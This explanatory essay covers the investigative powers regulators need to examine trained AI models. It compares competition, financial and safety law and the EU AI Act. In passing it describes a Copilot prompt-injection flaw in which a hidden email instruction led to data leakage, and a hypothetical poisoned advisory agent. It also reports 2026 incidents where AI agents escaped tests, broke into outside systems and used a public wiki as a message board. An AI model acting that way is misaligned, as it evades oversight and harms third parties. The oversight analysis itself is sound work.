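# What investigative powers an AI regulator needs for trained models

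## What a trained model is as evidence

An investigative power is a public body's legal authority to obtain evidence even if the holder is unwilling to give it. Competition authorities, financial supervisors and safety agencies have used such powers for decades, mostly to obtain documents and testimony. Governments are now giving similar powers to bodies that oversee artificial intelligence. One is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models (models able to perform a wide range of tasks) under the EU's AI Act.

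These bodies often investigate a trained model, also called a learned system, which is software whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. This makes it awkward as evidence, because a company can hand over every file that makes up the model and the recipient may still not know how it behaves.

### From training to a working product

Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's weights. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these weights during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the model processes an example and produces an output, and where the output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model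 does better. In the first stage, pre-training, a leading model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months.

The developer, meaning the company that trains the model, then refines it, for example by training it further on specialised data or rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. This post-training changes the same weights again. The finished weights do not record which data or round of feedback produced a given behaviour, so the training records provide evidence that the weights do not.

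Customers rarely use a model on its own. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and links to other applications. The system usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input, and it may also fetch documents for the model to read. An agent is a model connected by software to tools such as a browser or a payment service, so that it can carry out many steps by itself. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model, system or agent in its own work or products. It often has no copy of the weights and reaches the model through an API, an interface that sends requests to the developer's computers and receives the answers.

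Changing any of these parts can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, made in the early hours of 14 May. If that account is right, an expert with only the weights could have studied them for months without finding the cause.

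### Why the source code does not settle it

Credit scoring shows the difference between written rules and training. Suppose a lender's programmers write a scorecard that gives 30 points for a steady income and 20 for a clean repayment record, subtracts 15 for a recent default, and requires 40 for approval. Anyone who reads it can work out whether a given applicant will be approved and can see which rule to object to.

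A trained scorer comes out of a calculation:

$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_i L\big(f(x_i;w),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the information on past applicant $i$, and $y_i$ is the result the scorer should learn to predict, such as whether that person repaid. The function $f$ uses the weights $w$ to turn an applicant's information into a score, and $L$ is a penalty for getting a past case wrong. The calculation searches for the weights $w^{*}$ with the smallest total penalty. The source code contains $f$ and the instructions for the search, but not $w^{*}$. Running the same code on a different set of past applicants produces a different scorer.

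Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, call the program that does the searching the "trainer" and the program that scores applicants the "screener". They argue that nobody can determine what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it. They call this a mathematical impossibility, which is true of programs in general, although simple ones such as a three-line scorecard are easy to predict in practice. With a large trained model the practical difficulty is severe, because the numbers that decide the outcome are too many to read and no person chose them for a reason that someone could look up.

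The student lender Earnest Operations used both written rules and models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with Earnest, describes a "knockout rule" that refused any applicant who did not have at least a green card. Reading that rule is enough to know what it did. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was also fairly easy to understand, a scorecard whose variables and weights people had selected. One variable was the average default rate associated with the applicant's college. A reader could see that variable in the scorecard, but would need data on real applicants to establish that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, as the office alleged.

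The office alleged that Earnest then designed a later model, in part or in whole, to replicate its refinancing decisions. Underwriters had made some of those decisions at their discretion, with no written policy for exceptions. A model fitted to such decisions can reproduce the underwriters' habits without anyone writing a rule. When the software that generated reasons for refusals failed to give a specific one, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application, without insight into its decision. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. Under the remedy, Earnest must keep an inventory of the algorithms and data that trained each model, its parameters, the dates of its use and its fair-lending test results.

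As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, an investigator who can run a model can also change a single feature of an application, leave the rest alone and see whether the decision changes. No investigator can do this with a human loan officer. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about a customer's right to an explanation. A mobile operator had refused the customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that merely communicating an algorithm was not a sufficiently intelligible explanation, and suggested that it could be appropriate to show how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The case concerned a company's duty to an individual, so it does not define a regulator's powers, but a regulator that receives only the code has the same problem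 as the customer.

### Four questions and the evidence for each

Investigators examining a trained model may need to answer up to four questions. Which ones matter depends on the applicable law, because some rules depend only on the harm, while others depend on what the company knew or should have known.

| Question | Main evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Logs and transcripts | Deployer, developer or both |
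| What does the model tend to do? | Repeated tests | Anyone who can run the model can produce it |
| What caused the behaviour? | Weights, training records, records of changes, system prompts | Mostly the developer; the deployer for its own settings |
| What did the company know and do? | Internal documents and testimony | The company and its staff |

A log is a stored record of what a system received, produced and did. A transcript is the full record of one run of the model, including its use of tools and any written reasoning that the company kept. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies log each component separately, because a filter or connecting software can be at fault while the model works as intended. Their example is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, where a malicious email with hidden instructions could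 make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories described what happened, but Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning to find out why the assistant complied. They warn that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the model's answer.

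A transcript shows only one run. The same model can give different answers to identical inputs, so a single bad output may be a rare slip or standard behaviour, and only repeated tests can show which. Tests can also miss faults they weren't designed to detect, as happened with an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o in April 2025. The update made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. According to OpenAI, its evaluations before release "generally looked good" and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests the company used to decide on deployment specifically measured sycophancy.

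The cause was even harder to establish. OpenAI had combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and afterwards it could say only that together they "may have played a part", even though it had the weights, the data and the people who had made the changes. An outside investigator should expect access to narrow the range of possible causes, but not to produce certainty. Ezell and colleagues match kinds of record to kinds of cause. Investigators can use a log of changes to the model to look for faults in the system itself, and user prompts and tool records to examine the circumstances it encountered.

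None of this would show what OpenAI knew before release. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the company released the update anyway. To judge that decision, a regulator would look for the testers' notes, the messages in which someone weighed them, and the person who approved the release. The Earnest investigation also drew on such material. Internal chats showed concern that underwriters were misapplying adjustments, and the compliance officer never received the written certifications that company policy required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists board minutes, escalation threads and staff interviews as audit evidence alongside model weights and system logs. That seems right, since even perfect access to a model would not show what its developer knew.

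### Three levels of access

Black-box access lets the investigator send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. With grey-box access, the investigator also has deployment records, such as logs, system prompts, retrieved documents and traces of tool use, but not the weights. White-box access lets the investigator examine the weights and the model's internal activity, and ideally the training data and records as well.

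Any law that uses these terms should define them. Brundage and colleagues use "gray-box" for partial access to a model's internals, such as its written reasoning or the raw scores behind its outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for access to deployment records. If a law gave an agency a right to "grey-box access" without defining it, the agency could ask for a bank's tool logs and the bank could respond that the term refers to model internals such as raw scores. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also concede that their levels are idealised, since real investigators may have weights without training data, or logs without system prompts.

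They illustrate the levels with an invented incident. A regulated financial advisory firm deploys an agent that another company built. The agent has a system prompt, a store of documents to draw on, the history of each customer's dealings, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to refine the model, corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in the agent's inputs. A model update or a weakness in the transaction checks could also explain the incident.

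The firm, which has grey-box access, compares prompts, retrieved documents, tool traces and check logs. It finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the policy checks ran as configured. This rules out two explanations, or at least makes them less likely, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the finding as medium confidence. The model's provider, which has white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in the data used to refine the model, a finding they grade as high confidence. The regulator starts with black-box access, so it sees only the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to pass on. It can build an imitation of the model to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its inputs, and by then the provider has updated the model. They grade the regulator's conclusion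 as low confidence.

These grades come from reasoning about a hypothetical case, not from measurement, and "high" means higher than the other two. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that no one has yet evaluated their procedure across real investigations. They also caution that the provider's method, which estimates how much particular training examples influenced an output, is often approximate in large models and hard for outsiders to reproduce.

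Still, the pattern is plausible, and it is uncomfortable for a regulator. The company whose training data was at fault has the strongest evidence, while the regulator, which has to decide whether anyone broke the law, has the weakest. Some of the most telling evidence, such as the exact text the model was processing when it acted, disappears first unless someone has logged it. Even the provider's high-confidence finding doesn't cover whether its staff had noticed the bad data beforehand. Legal powers can change the regulator's position in the example, though.

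Regulators have traditionally investigated products through information requests, interviews and inspections. An information request is a written request for documents, data or answers, and replying may be voluntary or legally required. In an interview, officials question the people who built, tested, sold or used the product. In an inspection, officials enter a company's premises to examine and copy what they find.

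## What competition, financial and safety regulators can already compel

How much a regulator gets from an information request, interview or inspection depends on what the law requires before officials can use the power, what it lets them take, and what a company loses by refusing. These rules differ between competition, financial and safety regulators because their work differs. A competition authority is usually looking for something a company has hidden, a bank supervisor monitors a firm that cannot trade without permission, and an accident investigator arrives after the harm and tries to prevent the next one. An AI regulator could have to do any of this work.

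### Competition and consumer protection

Regulation 1/2003 gives the European Commission its powers to investigate cartels and abuses of market power (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2009). Under Article 18, the Commission can seek "all necessary information" from a company by simple request or by formal decision. It cannot fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it can fine one for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply. A formal decision is binding, and the Commission can also fine a company for a late or incomplete answer. In both cases, the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information it wants.

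Under Article 18, the Commission can send a binding request to a company it does not suspect, such as a rival or a customer, if that company holds information the Commission needs. Under Article 17, it can also study a whole industry where rigid prices or other circumstances suggest that something may be restricting competition.

The Commission's power over people is weaker. Article 19 allows interviews only with those who consent, so an engineer can decline to discuss how a model was trained. During an inspection, however, officials may ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents connected with the case, and the Commission can fine the company if the answer is misleading and nobody corrects it.

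Commission inspectors may enter business premises, examine and copy records on any medium, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. If the Commission orders an inspection by decision, the company must submit. If it resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, with police where appropriate. The Commission may inspect a private home only if it reasonably suspects that someone is keeping business records there that could prove a serious violation, and a national judge authorises the visit in advance.

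The phrase "irrespective of the medium" is probably wide enough to cover a file of model weights. But Article 20 only lets inspectors examine and copy records and ask for explanations. It does not expressly let them make the company run the model, and a copy of the weights is of little use to an agency that cannot run them.

The Commission punishes obstruction. It fined the energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal, and International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million in 2024 after an employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. The legal maximum is much higher, at 1% of the previous year's turnover, and the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company keeps refusing a binding request or an inspection.

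A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could face a one-off fine of up to €365 million, plus up to €5 million for each further day of refusal. The maximum fine for the competition offence itself is 10% of turnover, or €3.65 billion. At the highest daily rate, the company could refuse for about 657 days before its total penalties for obstruction matched the maximum fine for the offence. This calculation is crude, since the company would still owe the information and the Commission could send inspectors meanwhile. Still, anyone copying these percentages into an AI law should compare them with the penalty for any offence a company might want to hide.

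The European Commission's *Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) says the regulation's tools were designed for paper-based investigations and work less effectively when records are digital. It suggests three changes, none of which would let the Commission order a test: a separate power to order companies to preserve information, inspections that cover business records wherever a company stores them, and a power to summon people for questioning.

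Companies' advisers dislike much of this. *Comments to the European Commission on the Revision of EU Antitrust Procedures* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that preservation orders and wider inspections would probably cost far more than the extra evidence is worth. *A new dawn for dawn raids* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's account of a conference on the reform, concedes that inspectors now arrive at an office to find the data and many of the staff elsewhere. But it calls remote inspection a nightmare for competition lawyers, because searching a live platform is very different from searching data the company has copied.

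Unlike a copied set of documents, a live AI product may change from one day to the next, so officials who search or test it may not be examining the version that caused the complaint.

The reform is also late, and the 2003 powers still apply for now. According to the European Commission's web page *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, the consultation closed in October 2025 and a workshop followed in December. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the third quarter of 2026, but by June 2026 the law firm Mayer Brown was reporting that a draft would come in the first half of 2027.

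In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both competition and consumer protection law. Its main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, physical items, written answers or testimony. Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency issue one to anyone it has reason to believe holds material relevant to a possible violation, whether or not the recipient is a suspect. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a ten-year resolution that lets staff obtain these demands more quickly when investigating AI products and services.

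An FTC demand can compel testimony, which the European Commission cannot do under Regulation 1/2003. But the FTC is in a weaker position when a company refuses, because it cannot fine the company for ignoring a demand. It has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it then disobeys the court. The Commission can impose a fine itself, and the company has to go to court to overturn it.

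The FTC can also order companies to file special reports about their business under section 6(b) of the same act, without pursuing any particular violation. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships in AI. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies test for and monitor harm to children. The statutory penalty for not filing is only hundreds of dollars a day, though here too the agency can go to court.

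The 2025 orders come close to what an AI investigation needs, but a company can answer a question about how it tests by describing only the tests it chose to run. Before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI could have answered such a question fully without revealing anything about sycophancy.

### Finance

Bank supervisors can examine a bank without suspecting wrongdoing. US law requires an on-site examination of most insured banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for many smaller ones. Examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can hardly refuse, because it needs a charter and, in practice, deposit insurance. Supervisors can issue orders, impose fines and remove managers, and the bank can ultimately lose its right to operate.

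Unlike an antitrust inspection, a routine annual examination does not imply that a firm is suspected of wrongdoing. Supervisors can therefore become familiar with the firm's systems before anything goes wrong, and they have a baseline for comparison when something does.

Bank supervisors have also reviewed statistical models for years, since banks use them to approve loans, price assets and forecast losses. In the United States, the standard came from SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, document each one well enough for a newcomer to understand how it works and what its limits are, and have skilled, independent people challenge it. Examiners could ask for all of this, and much of it would already be in writing.

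The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same text to national banks. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the third agency involved, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as stating that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

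Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, reports that the guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI and agentic AI, while still covering other AI models. The guidance therefore applies to a trained credit scorer but not to an agent that answers customers and moves their money. Examiners can still ask a bank about its agent, because their authority comes from statute and not from the guidance. But the guidance doesn't give them a common standard for deciding whether the bank's answer is good enough.

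The European Central Bank (ECB) has more power over some models, because EU capital rules require a bank to get its supervisor's permission before it uses its own internal models to calculate the risk of its assets. A bank must hold more capital if its model rates those assets as riskier, so it has a reason to prefer a model that understates risk. The ECB sends teams to examine the documentation, data and staff behind a model, and its guide to these investigations lists model testing as one of the techniques they may use.

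Between 2016 and 2021, the ECB carried out a targeted review with 200 investigations of banks' models at 65 banks. It produced more than 5,000 findings and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines their required capital, by roughly €275 billion, or about 12%. Outside inspectors found these problems even though the models were professionally built, documented and internally validated.

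If the ECB is not satisfied, it can limit the use of the model, demand extra capital or withdraw permission. A bank therefore weakens its case by withholding evidence about its model, whereas a company under antitrust investigation may gain by withholding it. This pressure depends on the regulator being able to withdraw permission, and most AI developers need no licence to release a model. Capital models are also easier to check than chatbots, because predicted defaults can be compared with the defaults that later occur. There is no single equivalent measure for a general-purpose assistant.

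UK financial regulators can use outside experts when they lack expertise themselves. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can require a report on a firm from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or a technical specialist. The regulator decides what the report covers, and either approves the firm's choice of expert or appoints one itself. The firm pays in both cases. This suits AI investigations, where an agency might need a specialist in one kind of model for three months and not need one again. The weakness is that specialists who know the industry often want more work from it, so the regulator's control over the appointment matters.

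US regulators tried to go further with trading software and failed. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, proposed Regulation AT, which would have required automated traders to keep their source code in a repository and open it to the CFTC and the Department of Justice on request, like ordinary business records, without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a government agency might leak it or lose it to hackers.

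The CFTC revised the plan in 2016 so that the commissioners would have to approve each request for code. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who later chaired the agency, still voted against it, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020. The agency could already subpoena source code in an investigation, so the dispute was largely about when it could demand code. Firms that accepted examiners reading their accounts at any time would not accept the same for their code. AI developers are likely to feel at least as strongly about model weights, which a thief could use immediately.

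Financial supervisors can also have difficulty examining a model that another company owns. In May 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the National Credit Union Administration had no authority to examine the technology companies that serve credit unions. US bank regulators have that authority over companies that serve banks. The GAO had been asking Congress since 2015 to give the credit union regulator the same power. A credit union that buys an AI system can show its supervisor the contract and its own logs, but not weights or training records it never received.

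### Safety

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US aviation accidents and other major transport accidents. An accident is enough to trigger its powers, even if no one alleges wrongdoing. Investigators can enter the site, take charge of wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas that courts enforce. They can also test aircraft and parts. The manufacturer often takes part because it knows the aircraft best, but under federal law the Board alone decides what kind of test to run, who runs it and who may watch.

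The US National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The law also bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The idea is that people will speak more freely to an investigator who is not trying to make them pay. An AI regulator that also imposes fines could not credibly give the same assurance, so a government that wants such candour would probably need a separate investigative body.

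Much of the Board's success also depends on equipment that other rules require aircraft to carry, because its power to demand records is no help if the records were never made or have been erased. Airliners must have a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. When a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the event by the time investigators got it. The Board then asked Boeing for the paperwork on the plug's removal and refitting at the factory, and Boeing could find none.

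Road safety regulators rely more on what companies report. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies, under a standing order, to report certain crashes involving automated driving. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

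Cruise's written reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video, but that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it properly. It also found that staff who knew about the dragging did not point it out. Even if the law firm is right, officials depended on Cruise to tell them what mattered in a recording that Cruise held.

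In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and paid $500,000. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. The suspension was far more serious than either payment because Cruise's business depended on being allowed to put cars on the road. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, for reasons that included cost and competition.

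The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids some of this dependence by keeping its own staff at power plants. Under its rules as of 2025, a plant had to give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Plant staff were not allowed to warn colleagues that an inspector was coming. An operator that refused would put its licence at risk. Resident inspectors see ordinary working days as well as prepared presentations. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an evaluator placed inside a company. The arrangement is expensive, and it works partly because reactors stay in one place, whereas a developer can train a model in one country, store it in another and serve it from many others.

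### Orders to perform a test

Most of these powers let regulators collect evidence that already exists. With a trained model, the investigator often needs evidence that nobody has produced yet, such as the model's answers to questions the developer never thought to ask. Two recent British laws provide for this.

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over large technology companies. Section 69 lets the CMA require information from any person if it considers the information relevant to its work on digital markets. *Part 1 Digital Markets* shows the section as in force since 1 January 2025. The CMA can make the recipient generate information or keep information the recipient would otherwise discard. It can also require "a specified demonstration or test" and make a company change how it treats some or all of its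 users to produce the information.

If the CMA suspected that a shopping assistant favours its owner's store, it could order the company to ask the assistant 500 shopping questions, 20 times each, then repeat the exercise with the store's name changed and hand over all 20,000 answers. It could also require the company to alter the system prompt for a small share of real users and keep the logs. Kleinberg and colleagues' test for lending models works the same way, except that here the company has to run the test.

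The CMA can observe a test under section 71 only if it considers that a company has failed to comply with an information notice or to assist a skilled person. The power covers only companies that the CMA has designated as having strategic market status (entrenched power in a digital activity) or is investigating for a breach. Officials may observe remotely. The CMA cannot use the power on premises, equipment or people abroad, but it can reach information and services wherever the company stores or provides them. If a model ran on American servers, officials could probably watch the service respond but could not demand entry to the data centre.

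Other parts of the act fill gaps in the older EU regulation. The CMA can compel interviews with people in the UK and require a company to pay for a skilled person's report. With a warrant, its officers can demand passwords and operate equipment they find on the premises to produce information. The power to operate equipment might let them run a model themselves, if the premises held a working copy.

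The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* caps fines for refusing to provide information at 1% of worldwide turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover for each day the refusal continues. The CMA can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for complying with an information notice, and can fine that manager up to £30,000, plus up to £15,000 a day. Destroying or falsifying required information is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

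The CMA fined Euro Car Parks nearly £500,000 in February 2026 for ignoring notices under the act's consumer provisions, according to *The UK Competition and Markets Authority announces its first ever fine*, a note by the law firm Bristows. It was the first fine under the act for ignoring notices, and the case did not involve algorithms. The CMA rejected the company's excuse that it had taken the notices for a scam.

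The *Online Safety Act 2023* gives Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, similar powers that are stronger in one respect. Under section 100, Ofcom can require a service to let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, as its algorithms operate or as it performs a test. Ofcom must give seven days' notice and keep the demand proportionate, but it does not have to wait for the company to disobey. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* has a separate part on notices that require a test.

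Ofcom's live viewing power covers only the online services that the act regulates, mainly those that let users share content or search, and certain businesses that support them. Ofcom can also demand information from anyone else who appears to have it or be able to generate it. If a social network runs on another company's model, Ofcom could ask the developer for test results, but it could watch the test live only if the developer was itself a regulated service or one of those supporting businesses.

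A provider of a regulated service commits an offence if it fails to comply with an information notice or encrypts its answer to keep Ofcom from understanding it. Ofcom can also impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, which removes most of the incentive to refuse that remains under the 1% maximum. But Ofcom may have trouble collecting a fine. In October 2025 it fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests, after 4chan's lawyer had said that the site would not pay.

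The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order very large online platforms and search engines to provide access to their databases and algorithms and to explain them (Council of the EU, 2022). Inspectors can demand the same on site and bring outside experts. In January 2025 the Commission asked the social network X for internal documents on its recommendation system and for access to some of its APIs, so that officials could examine directly how posts spread.

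It is unclear whether "access to" an algorithm includes running it on inputs that the Commission chooses. The British acts clearly cover such tests. A right to an explanation is also limited by what the developer can explain.

A platform that defies an Article 72 monitoring order for access risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover but not daily payments, because Article 76 does not list such orders. The Commission can get around this by making a binding information request or ordering an inspection, since daily payments apply to those. A drafter who copied only the monitoring power would leave the regulator with a one-time fine, which a rich company could pay and still refuse access.

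Each of the three laws also applies only to its own subject. The CMA cannot order a test on the grounds that a model might help someone build a weapon, and Ofcom cannot order one on the grounds that an agent broke into a bank. The laws also give the regulator less control over testing than the NTSB has. The CMA can specify a test in detail, but the company normally runs it and selects the copy of the model to be tested. An AI law that adopted section 69 would also need to specify which version the company must test and how the regulator can confirm that it did.

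| | Competition, consumer and online regulation | Finance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power | Relevance to a case, a market study or the regulator's functions; stricter conditions for homes | Being a supervised firm; no suspicion needed | An accident, a reportable crash or, for nuclear plants, holding a licence |
| What officials can take | Documents, written answers and copies of records; testimony in the US and UK, but only voluntary interviews in the EU | Almost any record of the firm, including its models; expert reports at the firm's expense | Wreckage, recordings and crash reports; daily access to nuclear sites |
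| Power over tests | UK: the regulator can order them. EU: access to large platforms' algorithms, and explanations of them | The ECB can test banks' capital models | The NTSB decides how to test aircraft and parts |
| What happens on refusal | EU and UK: fines set by turnover, and some UK criminal offences. US: a court order, then contempt | Orders and fines; loss of permission to use a model or, in the end, to operate | Court-enforced subpoenas, fines, prosecution for false reports, or suspension of a permit |

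## Opening a case under the AI laws now in force

The EU, South Korea and several American states have passed laws specifically about AI that cover some subjects competition, financial and safety laws leave out. To open a case under one, a regulator has to learn that something went wrong and then find a provision that covers both the company and what it did. Both steps have been difficult in the most prominent early cases, in which AI agents escaped from tests in 2026 and broke into other organisations' computers.

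### How a regulator finds out

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may first hear of a problem from the developer. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act calls models with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations belongs to this group.

A company that builds a product on another company's model can also complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if it thinks the model's developer has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55. This right is narrow. If an agent broke into a hospital's servers, the hospital could write to the AI Office, but it could not lodge this kind of complaint unless it had built something on the model.

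The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an account of the office's first weeks of enforcement, that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool for employees. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" about a model, and can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs. The office can also act on its own initiative, for instance after reading about an incident in the press.

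A regulator may have to open a case without a company's report, because a duty to report depends on the company's cooperation. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not file the report that the act required. Outside researchers made the attack public on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

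OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it in time.

### From dialogue to a fine

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Before opening a case, it has to check when the model went on the market, because developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes.

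In an official answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where these are not enough. Articles 91 and 92 also mention an optional "structured dialogue" before a formal request. A company cannot insist on this dialogue, and the office cannot force the company to provide information during it.

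The formal step is an information request. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documents that the act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

Article 91 requires only the developer to answer the Commission's requests. Unlike the Commission's competition powers, it does not cover a cloud company, deployer or outside tester that holds the relevant logs. This omission is serious when the harm happened on someone else's servers.

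If the answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission edition). It must consult the Board, which represents the member states, but does not need its consent. The office can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It does not then have to show that an information request fell short.

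The European Commission then orders access to the model, which can include the weights under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

To impose a fine, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, gives it access to the file on request and allows it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission can use its investigative powers before opening proceedings. In an urgent case it can also keep a model off the market before then, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the act. Opening proceedings therefore serves mainly as notice to the company that a fine is possible, and gives investigators no new power over evidence.

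Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, a company that refuses to provide information or access can be fined up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaches of the main rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from Article 99(5), which covers false or incomplete answers about AI systems.

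For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion under Article 101, compared with €400 million on Christoph's reading. The €15 million ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

Refusing a request carries the same maximum fine as a violation, so a developer has less to gain by hiding a violation than a cartel member does under EU competition law. But Article 101 does not empower the Commission to impose a "periodic penalty payment", although it mentions one in a sentence about setting the amount. A company that pays its fine and still refuses therefore does not owe more each day. The Commission would have to send a new request and start again, or move to restrict the model.

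### Wider powers over AI systems

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems. It has no category for agents, but the European Commission considers that these rules cover them.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups of systems, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*. The first covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, like ChatGPT, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The second covers systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, such as an AI feature in Instagram or Google Search.

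National authorities supervise most other systems, such as a customer-service agent that a retailer builds on OpenAI's model. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office then has 30 days to pass on the information it considers relevant. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents complicate this division of authority and could delay intervention. That seems likely, since the fault may lie in the model, the connected software or the deployer's settings, and nobody may know which one when the case opens.

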